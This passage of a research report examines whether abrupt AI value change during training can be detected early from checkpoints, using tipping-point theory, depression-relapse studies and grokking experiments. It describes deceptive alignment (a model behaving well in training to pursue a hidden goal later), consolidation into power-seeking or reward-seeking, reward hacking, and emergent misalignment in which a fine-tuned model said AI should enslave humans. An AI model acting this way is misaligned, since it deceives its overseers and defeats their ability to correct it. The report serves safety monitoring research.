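# Detecting Warning Signs of Abrupt Value Change Across AI Training Checkpoints

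## What value reorganization means and what would count as a warning

Value reorganization is a lasting change in which goals or priorities govern an AI model's behaviour across many situations. Some AI safety researchers worry about one kind, goal consolidation, in which separate tendencies tied to particular situations come under one or a few general goals, which nobody may have chosen. If this happened within a short stretch of training, developers could test a model, find nothing wrong, and have a model with different priorities a few days later. It would therefore help to know whether anything measurable changes beforehand.

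"Value" and "goal" here mean what a model reliably prioritizes when two considerations conflict. In this sense, a model that reports its own errors even when doing so lowers its score prioritizes honesty over the score, whatever else may be happening inside it.

### How training works, and what a checkpoint is

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as small pieces called tokens and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. At each step, a procedure called gradient descent calculates which direction to change them so that the model does slightly better on the current batch of examples.

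Training steps are grouped into stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model practises predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that doing this well requires some model of people, since it is hard to continue a forum argument without a sense of what each participant wants. The later stages are called post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model practises imitating example answers. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. These two methods overlap, because developers often turn preferences into a score and then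 run reinforcement learning on it. A model can also score well in a way its developers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. Developers can save one at any step, but checkpoints take up a lot of space, so researchers limit how many they keep. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), a study of how a model learns grammar, saved checkpoints between step 100 and step 30,800, close together early on, when behaviour changes fast, and further apart later. That schedule is sensible for studying grammar, but it would be a poor one for detecting a sudden change late in training, when the checkpoints are furthest apart.

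A model's weights stay the same while it answers a question, but its activations, the numbers that pass through the network, change with each input. Researchers look for trait directions, which are weighted combinations of activations that have high values when the text shows a particular trait, such as dishonesty.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) fine-tune a model by leaving a large weight matrix *W* unchanged and learning a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model runs on *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16 (the width of the thin matrices), *B* and *A* together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. A checkpoint only needs to store the thin matrices, so researchers can save one every few steps. However, a change confined to a small correction may not resemble one that spreads through all the weights of a full-scale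 run.

### How many tendencies might become one goal

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization*, a post in circulation by October 2023, states the hypothesis most clearly. Ngo describes an agent that comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His shortest summary is "grokking values". Grokking is the sudden jump in performance on unseen examples that some small networks show long after they have fitted their training data.

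The argument starts with training that rewards whatever works on the tasks at hand, from which the model picks up many local tendencies. Users approve of some, such as honesty and obedience, approve of others only in some situations, such as curiosity or acquiring more tools, and reward others by mistake, such as appearing trustworthy without being so. In familiar situations these tendencies are compatible, and Ngo expects the resulting behaviour to be broadly acceptable, because any extreme misconduct would conflict with many of them at once.

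Then the model meets situations where the tendencies conflict. For example, a coding agent that has learned both to finish on time and to be open about mistakes might find a serious bug five minutes before the deadline. The two habits don't determine which one should give way. A more general goal would resolve this conflict and many later ones. Gradient descent also has a known bias towards simple solutions, so the general goal may take over, with the old tendencies surviving only as means to it. In one of Ngo's examples, obedience and appearing trustworthy turn into a goal of getting high reward. In another, curiosity and stockpiling resources turn into a goal of gaining power over the world. He also gives benign cases. For example, human morality and cooperation with other AIs might turn into benevolence towards other agents. He calls the opposing pressure, to keep existing values as they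 are, "conservatism".

*How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the edited transcript of a talk by Evan Hubinger, describes a more specific and more worrying route. Early in training, a model picks up proxies, rules of thumb that happen to correlate with reward. His example is a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right of the screen because the gold coin was always there. Later the model comes to understand that it is in training and what the training rewards. Hubinger argues that a small modification then improves performance a lot. Gradient descent turns a proxy into a long-term goal, so that the model pursues coins for all time and not just in the current episode. A model with such a goal would behave perfectly in training, since that is how it gets to pursue coins later. Its score would no longer depend on what the goal is, so training would stop correcting the goal, which Hubinger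 describes as having "crystallized".

This is hard to catch on checkpoints because Hubinger's deceptive model is, by construction, indistinguishable from a well-intentioned one in its training behaviour. A warning would have to come earlier, or from the model's internals. Ngo adds that novel inputs might set off the consolidation, in which case tests on familiar inputs could miss it.

No one has documented goal consolidation in a language model. Both accounts are arguments about what training ought to produce, and Ngo acknowledges that his is very speculative.

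### Reasons to doubt it

One commenter under Ngo's post asks why a general goal should ever replace the specific ones. An agent that values three things could use a fourth that summarizes them as a shortcut for quick calculation and still value the original three. Ngo replies that the three were never well defined. When two rules conflict, they don't determine what to do, and once a broader principle does, the rules themselves look different.

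Another commenter suggests the simpler solution of adding a special case in which rule X overrides rule Y. Expert chess players seem to do this, as their rules become more specific and gain more exceptions as they improve. This may be the strongest alternative to reorganization, because a large network has ample room to store exceptions.

Marks and colleagues give a persona account, in which a pretrained model can already simulate many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, post-training adjusts a character's traits rather than building a new goal from parts. The LessWrong post *are we aligning the model or just its mask* explains that post-training yields a distribution of possible Assistants, and the conversation so far or the developer's instructions affect which one appears, so the model's values could keep depending on context indefinitely.

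Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* specifically disputes Hubinger's route. He lists four properties a model would need for it, starting with goal-directed behaviour, and puts the chance of deceptive alignment under 1% with default training methods.

Values might also change slowly. Ngo notes that gradient descent works by small local adjustments, and he describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which a broad value narrows. For example, a model that pursues resources in general may end up pursuing money if it is trained only where money is the resource. When asked whether a model's proxies could give way gradually, Hubinger said he thought the change would be "incremental and continuous", though he was discussing a different path, on which the model ends up aiming at what its trainers want.

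Much of this depends on how networks resolve conflicts between tendencies, which is at least partly testable. If one general goal determines a model's choices, a researcher who has seen its choices in ten conflicts should be able to predict the eleventh. If the choices depend on a patchwork of exceptions, the prediction should be much less reliable.

### Three candidate signs

One possible warning sign is that a model's stated values become less consistent. A researcher can measure this by asking every checkpoint the same question about priorities in several wordings and counting how often the answers disagree. If one priority is displacing another, the two may have about equal influence for a while, and a trivial change of wording could then change the answer well before the new priority becomes dominant. Research on tipping points suggests another reason, critical slowing down, in which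 a system close to losing its stability recovers more slowly from small disturbances. But answers can also become less consistent when the model's priorities have not changed. For example, a stage of training that teaches the model to reason at length before answering will disturb its replies to one-word survey questions.

A model's behaviour in tasks, which can differ from what it says about its values, might vary more across prompts. A new general goal would presumably take hold first where the old tendencies conflict most, so the model would act on it in some scenarios and not yet in others. Variation should then rise, and later fall as the goal spreads to the remaining scenarios. Variation can also rise without any change in values, because the training run is breaking down. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, most failed runs show trouble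 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly drops. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is, falls towards zero, or the output suddenly diverges from that of a reference model. Agents that use tools start to produce text that the tools cannot parse. Such an agent will also look erratic on a values test.

Internal representations might shift, and the case for an early signal is stronger here because machinery can form before it controls the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, gives the example of grokking, in which the part of the network that computes the general solution grows gradually while the model still relies on memorized answers, and performance jumps only later. The survey stresses that internal and behavioural changes need not coincide or be equally abrupt, and that a sharp overall change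 can come from many components that each change smoothly. Ordinary learning can also cause these shifts, since a model that is picking up a new programming language will show shifting activations too.

Ngo's account suggests that internal measurements could also miss a large change in values. Consolidation could keep nearly every old goal and change only which ones are ends and which are means, and the distance between two checkpoints' weights might then be small.

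### Precursor, detection and drift

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes detecting a failure from warning of it in advance. That distinction matters most here, though the paper studies a much smaller event, a response falling into endless repetition. An alarm counts as an early warning only if it comes before the first token of the loop. One of the paper's monitors checks only whether a response has reached the length limit. It separates failed responses from healthy ones almost perfectly but can't give early warning, because it fires only after the loop has used up the whole response. On two models, monitors that read activations gave a median first alarm 137 to 232 tokens before the loop, but on a third model the same kind of monitor mostly fired after the loop had begun.

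The same definitions apply to checkpoints as to tokens. In a hypothetical run of 10,000 steps with a checkpoint every 500, the researchers decide beforehand to count the change as having happened once the model puts one particular goal first in at least 60% of a fixed set of conflict scenarios and keeps doing so for three more checkpoints.

| Step | What the researchers see | What it is |
|---|---|---|
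| 500 onwards | Distance from the starting model grows steadily | Plain drift |
| 4,500 | Disagreement between reworded answers crosses its limit | An alarm, and possibly a precursor |
| 6,000 | The model reaches the 60% criterion | Onset |
| 6,000 | A monitor of behaviour crosses its limit | Concurrent detection |
| 7,500 | The criterion has held for three more checkpoints | Confirmation that the change lasts |

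The lead time is 1,500 steps, but because of the gaps between checkpoints, the real interval could be anywhere from about 1,000 to 2,000. Running the tests uses up some of that interval.

Whether the alarm at step 4,500 counts as a precursor depends on other runs. If a second run crosses the same limit at step 3,000 and finishes with its priorities unchanged, the alarm in that run is false. If eight of ten runs that later change cross the limit, and so do seven of ten that never change, the alarm carries almost no information about which runs will change. Drift has the same weakness because it grows in nearly every run and eventually passes any low limit.

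Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. If errors were independent, a check with a 5% false alarm rate, applied at 20 checkpoints, would give at least one false alarm in 64% of runs where nothing happens. De Negri and colleagues avoid this by limiting the share of healthy responses that raise an alarm anywhere in the response. A checkpoint monitor would likewise need to limit the share of healthy training runs that raise any alarm.

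### The cases that stand in for it

No one has recorded an instance of goal consolidation, so researchers have to learn from events that partly resemble it. The closest in subject matter is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow harmful task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley et al. fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model said that AI should enslave humans and gave malicious advice on matters unrelated to code. The effect did not appear when the training examples included a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a security class. The group later published the work in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese summary of that paper, gives the rate of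 misaligned answers on a chosen set of unrelated questions as about 20%, compared with 0% for the original model.

That is a broad change from a narrow cause, which makes it valuable. It still falls short of one goal governing everything, because roughly four in five answers to those questions were not misaligned. Marks and colleagues interpret it as a shift in character. In their view, someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious in general, and training moves the Assistant towards that sort of person.

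| Stand-in case | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Grokking in small networks | Whether internal measures move before a sudden change in performance | Anything about values |
| Value change in ordinary post-training | How much stated values move in a normal run, and so how many false alarms to expect | What precedes an abrupt change, unless one occurs |
| Emergent misalignment | Which signals accompany a broad change whose cause researchers control | Whether a change that nobody planted would look the same |
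| Reward hacking in reinforcement learning | Whether a learned exploit spreads into wider misconduct, and when | That a single general goal lies behind the misconduct |
| A laboratory's look back through its training records | What real, large-scale training left behind before a known problem | Whether anyone would have recognized the signal at the time |

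## Why an abrupt change might be preceded by instability

Some systems lose stability gradually and then change all at once. A shallow lake can stay clear for years while nutrients run into it, because water plants keep the water clear and clear water lets the plants grow. Past a certain nutrient level, the plants can no longer keep the water clear, and the lake turns murky. Reducing the nutrients to just below that level does not bring the plants back. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dakos, 2011), a thesis, uses such lakes to introduce the theory of tipping points. It includes a 2009 *Nature* review that Dakos wrote with Marten Scheffer and others, which proposed that very different systems might show the same warning signs before they tip. If a model's old priorities reinforce one another in a similar way, its checkpoints might show those signs too.

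### Critical slowing down and flickering

The usual picture is a ball in a valley. The ball's position represents the state of the system, and after a small push it rolls back to the bottom. As conditions approach the tipping point, the valley becomes shallower and the ball takes longer to return, an effect called critical slowing down. The ball may rest in almost the same place throughout, so its average position is a poor guide to how close the system is to tipping.

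Dakos shows this with the equation dx/dt = γ(x − a)(x − b), where x is the state, γ sets the speed, and a and b are the two points at which x stops changing. If a is smaller than b, the system settles at a, but it does not return there if pushed past b. A small disturbance from a shrinks at the rate γ(b − a), so recovery slows as the gap between a and b narrows. With γ = 1 and a gap of 1, the disturbance falls to about 37% of its original size in one unit of time. With a gap of 0.1, that takes ten units. The recovery rate reaches zero when the gap closes.

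Few natural systems allow researchers to push them and time the recovery, but small random disturbances hit nearly all of them constantly. The simplest model of this is:

x(t+1) = φx(t) + noise

Suppose x is the difference between how often a model currently puts honesty first, on a fixed set of conflict questions, and how often it usually does. The number φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of that difference that remains one step later. The noise is a fresh disturbance with variance σ². Once the fluctuations have settled to a constant variance V, the part carried over contributes φ²V and the new noise adds σ², so V = φ²V + σ². This rearranges to V = σ²/(1 − φ²). With σ² = 1, it gives:

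| φ | Variance | Typical size of a fluctuation | Steps for a disturbance to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| 0.98 | 25.3 | 5.0 | 34 |

The noise is equally strong in all three rows, so the fluctuations grow because earlier disturbances are still present when new ones arrive. In this model φ is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between one value and the next, so each value resembles the last more closely as the variance rises.

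Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) argue in *Tipping points* that rising variance and rising autocorrelation count as a warning only when they occur together. In the continuous version of the model, the ratio of the variance to the time over which values stay correlated depends only on the noise. If the variance rises alone, the noise may simply have become stronger. If the autocorrelation rises alone, the noise would have to weaken by exactly enough to cancel the expected rise in variance. They make this argument against earlier work by Dakos and others, which found rising autocorrelation before eight abrupt climate changes. Requiring both signs seems sensible for training too, because the noise there is rarely constant.

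Near a tipping point, a system often already has a second stable state. Strong noise can then push the system into that state and back several times before it stays there, which researchers call flickering. Dakos cites evidence that the climate alternated rapidly between cold and warm before the last major cold spell of the ice age ended. Similarly, a model might favor honesty in 80% of conflicts at one checkpoint, 30% at the next and 80% again at the one after. A histogram of such results would have two humps, whereas slowing down alone would widen a single hump. If onset requires the new priority to last, flickering comes before onset, but a developer who released the middle checkpoint would still have released a model with the changed behavior.

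### Changes that come without warning

A random shock can push a system out of a valley that has not become any shallower. Ditlevsen and Johnsen simulated such jumps with the valleys left unchanged, and neither the variance nor the autocorrelation rose beforehand. They also examined an ice-core record of the abrupt warmings of the last ice age, called Dansgaard-Oeschger events, and found no event that was preceded by a significant rise in both measures. They concluded that noise had caused these jumps and that predicting such events might be "wishful thinking". The equivalent in training is gradient noise. Each step uses a random batch of examples, so its direction differs from the one the full dataset would give, and an unusual run of batches could in principle push a model into a different set of priorities.

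A sudden outside push also gives no warning. *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology* (Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues, 2024) gives the death of a loved one as an example in people, and treatment that stops overnight as an example of conditions changing too abruptly. The obvious counterpart in training is a switch to a new dataset. In emergent misalignment experiments, researchers choose when to switch the model to harmful data, so the theory gives no reason to expect a warning sign before the switch. A sign might still appear between the switch and the change in behaviour if the new data weakens the old priorities gradually.

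Forcing can also be too fast for the system to track. Conditions may pass the threshold before the fluctuations grow, or the valley may move faster than the ball can follow. A developer who sharply raises the learning rate (the size of each training step) over a few dozen steps could cause such a change, with too few measurements to show a trend.

The variance may not rise even when a system approaches a threshold gradually, according to *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012). Critical slowing down also precedes some smooth changes, so a developer who saw the signs would still not know that the coming change would be abrupt.

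### How the signals did in lakes and patients

Controlled experiments with lasers and neurons have confirmed that critical slowing down occurs, and it has also appeared in a whole lake. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment that gradually added top predators to one lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. However, the food web was already reorganizing by then, so the signals gave less warning of the start of the change, and possibly none.

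The signals have a much worse record where nobody controlled the cause of the transition. Helmich and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 126 ecosystems that found the signals before only 13% of transitions. Dakos offers epilepsy as a promising case because the variance of brain activity can rise minutes before a seizure, but *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019) later contested this case.

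Depression is a useful comparison because it is poorly understood and is measured by asking questions, as a language model's stated values would be. Much of the early enthusiasm for warning signals in depression came from the data of one man, who reported his mood up to ten times a day for 239 days while he came off antidepressants. *Network resilience* (2020) describes the warning signals that rose before his relapse, which *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context* dates to day 127.

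Larger studies followed, and Helmich and colleagues compiled nine that tracked changes within each person. The table gives their figures for rising autocorrelation in the five studies that compared reasonably sized groups. A false alarm here is a signal in someone who had no abrupt change. The ranges come from different emotions and analysis settings.

| Who took part | With / without a change | Signal before a change | False alarms |
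|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults at risk, daily for 183 days | 26 / 71 | 24–30% | 24–30% |
| People with bipolar disorder, 5 times a day for 122 days | 7 to depression, 8 to mania / 9 | 25–36% | 16–25% |
| People in remission from depression, 5 times a day for 122 days | 19 / 18 | 37–42% | 6–22% |
| People starting therapy for depression, 5 times a day for 122 days | 9 / 32 | 44% | 27% |
| People in remission from recurrent depression, 10 times a day on 24 days | 22 / 20 | 0% | 0% |

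Among the young adults, the signal was as common in people who stayed well as in people who got worse, so it did not help predict who would get worse. This result comes from one method of analysis; a stricter one gave few false alarms but caught at most 10% of the changes. The results for people in remission are the most encouraging. Smit, Helmich and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal*, followed 37 people who were stopping antidepressants and collected an average of 524 reports from each. When they combined variance and autocorrelation, signals preceded only 32.9% of recurrences. They call this the first systematic evidence that the signals are more common before a recurrence. Activity trackers did slightly better in a smaller group. *Risk Ahead* reports at least one signal in 8 of 16 people whose depression returned and in 2 of 9 whose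 depression did not.

The therapy study shows how easily a monitor can look better than it is. According to its abstract, *Detecting Impending Symptom Transitions Using Early-Warning Signals* found that autocorrelation rose in at least one emotion for 89% of the people whose symptoms abruptly improved and 62.5% of the others. Those percentages represent 8 of 9 people and 20 of 32. Of the 28 people with a signal, 29% improved abruptly, compared with 22% of all participants. A checkpoint monitor that tracks dozens of values and sounds an alarm when any one of them fluctuates would have the same problem.

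All nine studies collected their data before anyone knew who would change, but the researchers looked for signals afterwards, knowing who had changed and when. Helmich and colleagues expect more false alarms in real use, because a live monitor tests repeatedly. They also point out that nobody has settled whether a signal two months before a relapse counts as a true alarm.

*Realtime monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence* tested a much simpler measure, whether people had begun to feel more restless than usual, and it did better. Restlessness rose in 68.3% of those whose symptoms returned and in 26.3% of those who stayed well. Critical slowing down does not predict this rise, because in the theory the fluctuations grow while the average stays the same. Variability may still add information. *Monitoring emotional intensity and variability to forecast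 depression recurrence in real time* (2024) followed 41 people, 22 of whom relapsed. Rising variability preceded only 23–36% of the relapses, but it gave false alarms in at most 16% of the people who did not relapse, and for most emotions it improved on monitoring the average alone. Anyone who proposes an instability measure for checkpoints should therefore first show that it predicts abrupt change better than a shift in the model's average answers does.

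Instability doesn't show which way a change will go. *A complex systems approach to the study of change in psychotherapy*, a 2020 review, describes studies in which larger fluctuations preceded both sudden improvements and sudden setbacks in therapy, though according to the review there are too few studies for firm conclusions.

Religious conversion is closer to a change of values, and research on it describes a similar run-up. In 1965 the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark, who had studied converts to a small millenarian group, listed lasting tension and a search for religious answers among the conditions that preceded conversion. But converts usually describe their earlier lives after their new religion has taught them how to understand those years, so they may remember an ordinary bad year as a crisis. Interviews with converts also leave out everyone who had a crisis, searched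 for answers and never converted, so researchers can't use them to estimate a false alarm rate. Researchers face both problems when they search the records of a training run they already know went wrong.

### What would have to be true of checkpoints

An experiment in *Feature Lottery?* (2026) suggests how the theory might carry over to training. The experiment trained an image model normally for two passes through its data, then altered the training in some runs. Its signal is based on the ratio of a quantity to the critical value at which the theory predicts a qualitative change. In a run that switched to very small batches, the logarithm of this ratio was 6.98 after 25 batches, compared with 6.48 in a healthy run. The training loss, which measures the model's errors, differed by only 0.06, less than it varied from batch to batch. The signal therefore distinguished the altered run sooner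 than the loss did, but only after the change had been made, and it later predicted an improvement in the model's accuracy.

Measurements would have to be close together to reveal critical slowing down in a language model. In the simple model, the correlation between two values k steps apart is φ to the power k. Even at φ = 0.98, checkpoints 500 steps apart have a correlation of about 0.00004, which is too small to show a rise in autocorrelation. At 10 steps apart, the correlation is 0.82. Wide spacing doesn't hide the variance in the same way, but an estimate from 20 independent measurements has a standard error of about a third of the variance. Without the autocorrelation, researchers also can't apply Ditlevsen and Johnsen's rule that both variance and autocorrelation must rise.

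The learning rate would have to be stable too. Near the bottom of a simple valley, each training step multiplies a small displacement by φ = 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the valley's curvature. If ηh is 0.1, φ is 0.9. Halving the learning rate raises φ to 0.95 even though the valley's shape hasn't changed, and it cuts the variance by about half because each step adds less noise. Developers commonly lower the learning rate over a run, so a monitor that tracks only autocorrelation could raise false alarms in healthy runs. It would help to compare only runs with the same learning rate schedule, or to measure only while the rate is constant.

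The hardest condition to check is that the change comes from a gradual loss of stability. The theory describes a system that has roughly settled while conditions around it change slowly. But a model in training keeps changing, and variance can rise merely because an average is shifting. Ngo's account might fit the theory if conflicts between a model's tendencies gradually destabilize an arrangement that was previously stable. Hubinger's account fits less well, because in it gradient descent makes a small modification that improves performance immediately, and the model may not have to leave a stable state first. Researchers disagree about whether grokking, which is far easier to study, involves a loss of stability.

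The choice of measurement also matters, because a system slows down mainly in the direction in which it is losing stability, and a model with billions of weights has many directions. A model's answers to a survey of political opinions, for example, might stay steady even when its honesty was about to drop abruptly. *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points* (Lohmann and Gottwald, 2025) addresses this problem for complex systems in general.

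Researchers can copy a checkpoint and disturb the copy, which is impossible with the climate. They could train the copy briefly on a few examples that favour the rival priority, return it to the ordinary data and count the steps until its answers recover. If recovery from the same small disturbance took 50 steps at one checkpoint and 400 at a later one, with the learning rate unchanged, that would be direct evidence of slowing down. When Dakos compared the proposed signals in three models of desertification, slower recovery from a disturbance was the only one that worked in all of them.

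## Grokking and other sudden learning in small networks

Grokking is a delayed jump in a network's performance on examples it wasn't trained on. Researchers first reported it in 2022, in small networks learning modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 60 + 50 is 13. There are 9,409 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 96, and a typical experiment trains a network on half of them and tests it on the rest. The network gets nearly every training sum right within a few hundred steps but does badly on the test sums. It then seems to make no progress for a long time, until its test accuracy climbs past 90% at around step 2,900.

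Grokking is useful for studying warning signs mainly because test accuracy shows when the change happened and the networks are small enough for one personal computer to train dozens in a day. Researchers can also repeat a run from different random starting weights and compare runs that grok with runs that never do. Four preprints from 2026 report possible warning signs, but each describes only its own runs, so the numbers are provisional until other groups repeat the experiments.

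### Whether the order of training matters

Training on batch A and then batch B usually leaves a network with slightly different weights from training on B and then A. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, uses the size of that difference, the commutator defect, as a warning sign. Let θ be the current weights, g_A and g_B the gradients on the two batches, and η a small step size. The two orders lead to:

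θ_AB = θ − ηg_A(θ) − ηg_B(θ − ηg_A(θ))

θ_BA = θ − ηg_B(θ) − ηg_A(θ − ηg_B(θ))

The defect is the distance between these two end points, divided by the lengths of the two steps:

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

If each batch's gradient were the same at every setting of the weights, the order of the steps would make no difference and D would be zero. D is larger where a step on one batch changes the gradient on the other, so it is a rough measure of curvature. For small steps, the difference between the end points is about η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), where H_A and H_B describe how quickly each gradient changes with the weights. Each term contains one gradient but the denominator contains two, so D can also rise because the gradients have shrunk, which tends to happen once a network has fitted its training examples.

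Xu calculates D for five random pairs of batches every 100 to 500 steps and takes the median. The alarm fires when this median first exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting level (the median of the first three measurements).

The main test uses SCAN, a benchmark in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Xu trained networks of about 1.5 million weights on 2,048 commands. A network counted as having grokked once it translated at least 98% of the unseen commands correctly in three consecutive tests. Of 13 runs at five learning rates, 12 grokked. The alarm fired before grokking in 11 of those 12 runs and never fired in the other one.

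The last column of this table, which covers six of the 11 runs, gives the lead that Xu's fitted rule would produce.

| Learning rate | Alarm (step) | Grokking (step) | Actual lead | Lead from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 800 | 1,700 | 900 | 970 |
| 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 800 | 1,030 |
| 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 2,500 | 2,650 |
| 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 | 14,500 | 13,600 |
| 0.00005 | 2,000 | 27,000 | 25,000 | 25,200 |
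| 0.00001 | 3,000 | 115,000 | 112,000 | 139,600 |

Across the 11 runs, the alarm fired between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came between steps 1,700 and 115,000. The longest lead times came from runs that grokked late, not from especially early alarms. The alarm fired at step 1,500 in two runs with the same learning rate, but one grokked 2,500 steps later and the other 14,500. A developer watching the defect would have known that something was changing, but not whether to expect grokking soon.

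The rule is Δt = 0.149·t^1.18, where t is the step at which the network groks and Δt is the lead, or t minus the alarm step. It accounts for 99% of the variation in the leads, but it can't be used as a forecast because t is unknown until the network has grokked. The close fit is also less impressive than it looks, because the alarm step is usually small compared with t, so the rule mostly relates t to itself.

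Xu emphasizes that the exponent is above 1, which means slower runs give proportionally longer warnings. An alarm that always fired at the same step would produce this pattern too. If it fired at step 1,000, a run that grokked at step 2,000 would have a lead of 1,000 steps, while a run that took five times as long, grokking at step 10,000, would have nine times the lead, or 9,000 steps.

The rule breaks down for runs longer than about 39,000 steps, where it gives a lead longer than the run itself. For the run that grokked at step 115,000, it puts the alarm about 25,000 steps before training began. The rule is also unreliable for predicting grokking from an alarm. An alarm at step 1,500 could mean grokking at about step 4,700 or about step 29,000. No grokking time gives an alarm later than about step 2,400, yet one of the real alarms came at step 3,000.

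### Alarms in runs that never grok

Xu's earlier paper, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), applies the same measure to six formulas in modular arithmetic. Networks grokked on four of them, including addition and multiplication. On the other two, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, test accuracy never passed 78%. In each of 12 runs on the four learnable formulas, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%.

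A larger set of 108 runs covered six learning rates. The four learnable formulas, which account for 72 of the runs, grokked at every learning rate, but Xu could fit a rule for the lead to only 43 runs with a detectable alarm. Many of the others probably had high learning rates, at which the defect barely rises, grokking takes under 1,000 steps, and Xu describes the alarm as concurrent with grokking.

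False alarms are a bigger problem. On the two formulas that networks never grokked, the defect rose to between 30 and 50 times its starting level, past the tenfold threshold. It also rose when Xu trained networks on the learnable formulas without weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and those networks did not generalize. In runs that grokked, the defect eventually reached at least 513 times its starting level, so a threshold of 100 would separate the two groups. But that threshold would give a later warning, and the published lead times were all measured with the tenfold one. The two groups overlap early in training, when a warning would be most useful. Xu concludes that the defect can be used to detect that a network is reorganizing but not to predict whether it will grok.

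The later paper is less careful about this. It reports no false positives in six control runs on SCAN and a second task, but Xu counted how many of the controls grokked, which was none. A false alarm rate requires the number of controls in which the alarm fired.

To test whether the defect helps cause grokking, Xu repeatedly pushed the weights in the direction in which the two training orders differ. In modular arithmetic, this did not bring grokking forward, even when each push was 500 times the size of a normal gradient step. In the later paper's Dyck task, where a network tracks how deeply parentheses are nested, a single push cut the time to grokking from about 2,900 steps to about 1,500. On SCAN, a single push prevented grokking within the training budget, while milder, repeated noise led to grokking at step 8,500. That is about 11% faster than the fastest unmodified run, which took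 about 9,500 steps, although Xu reports the gain as 32%. In the main experiment, all three runs at the same learning rate had grokked by step 7,200.

Restricting movement had more consistent effects. Xu weakened the part of each update that lay outside the network's main directions of movement. At three-quarters strength, this delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, whereas a similar restriction to random directions changed the timing by less than 50 steps. Restrictions of this kind also delayed or prevented grokking on SCAN and Dyck. Grokking seems to depend on movement that the restriction removes, but a high defect may only be a symptom of that movement.

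### Signals in the activations

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure how many directions a network's activations vary in. They record the activations just before the output layer for 512 examples and calculate the share of the total variance, p_k, that lies in each of *d* independent directions. The normalized spectral entropy is:

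H = −(Σ p_k log p_k) / log *d*

It equals 1 if the variance is the same in every direction and 0 if all the variance is in one direction. Their networks have 128 directions, so variance spread equally over about 44 of them would give an entropy of 0.78, and variance spread equally over about 19 would give 0.61.

In ten runs on modular addition, entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 at grokking, which came at step 14,360 on average. Truong and colleagues treat 0.609 as a critical threshold that every run crosses before it groks, but entropy at grokking ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so some networks must have grokked before reaching the threshold. The average lead time they report, 1,020 steps, comes from a different rule, which raises an alarm when entropy drops by more than 0.05 over five measurements. On a task of combining rearrangements of five objects, that rule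 gave early warning in only 5 of 10 runs.

They also estimate the time remaining from the current entropy. Unlike Xu's rule, this is a forecast, though it needs a threshold from earlier runs that grokked. Its 95% range is about 6,000 steps in either direction, which is wide for runs that typically grok after about 14,000.

Entropy also gives false alarms. Truong and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron, a simpler kind of network, on a smaller version of the addition task. Its entropy fell to 0.15, far below the threshold, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

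*Feature Lottery?* attaches a simple clustering model to the activations without letting it affect the network. All the cluster centres start in the same place. β describes how tightly the points gather around a centre, and λ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. Once β exceeds a critical value, β_c = 1/λ, any small difference between the centres grows and they separate. If λ is 4, the critical value is 0.25. The warning signal is the ratio β/β_c, which passes 1 when the centres begin to separate.

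The ratio passed 1 at about step 37 in three standard grokking runs and at about step 36 in three control runs without weight decay. The networks in the standard runs grokked at about step 8,900, but none in the control runs grokked within 50,000 steps, even though the ratio finished higher there. Weight decay largely determined when grokking happened. Reducing it from 1.0 to 0.1 delayed grokking from about step 8,900 to about step 147,000 but hardly changed when the ratio passed 1. A developer would have learned more from the weight decay setting than from when the ratio passed 1.

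Even a reliable signal of change might not show whether the change is bad. *Feature Lottery?* presents the same ratio as an early sign of both useful structure forming and a training failure called representation collapse. Grokking itself is an improvement. Such a signal could justify a closer look at a checkpoint, but stopping a training run would require evidence about what the model was becoming.

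### Does the memorized solution lose stability?

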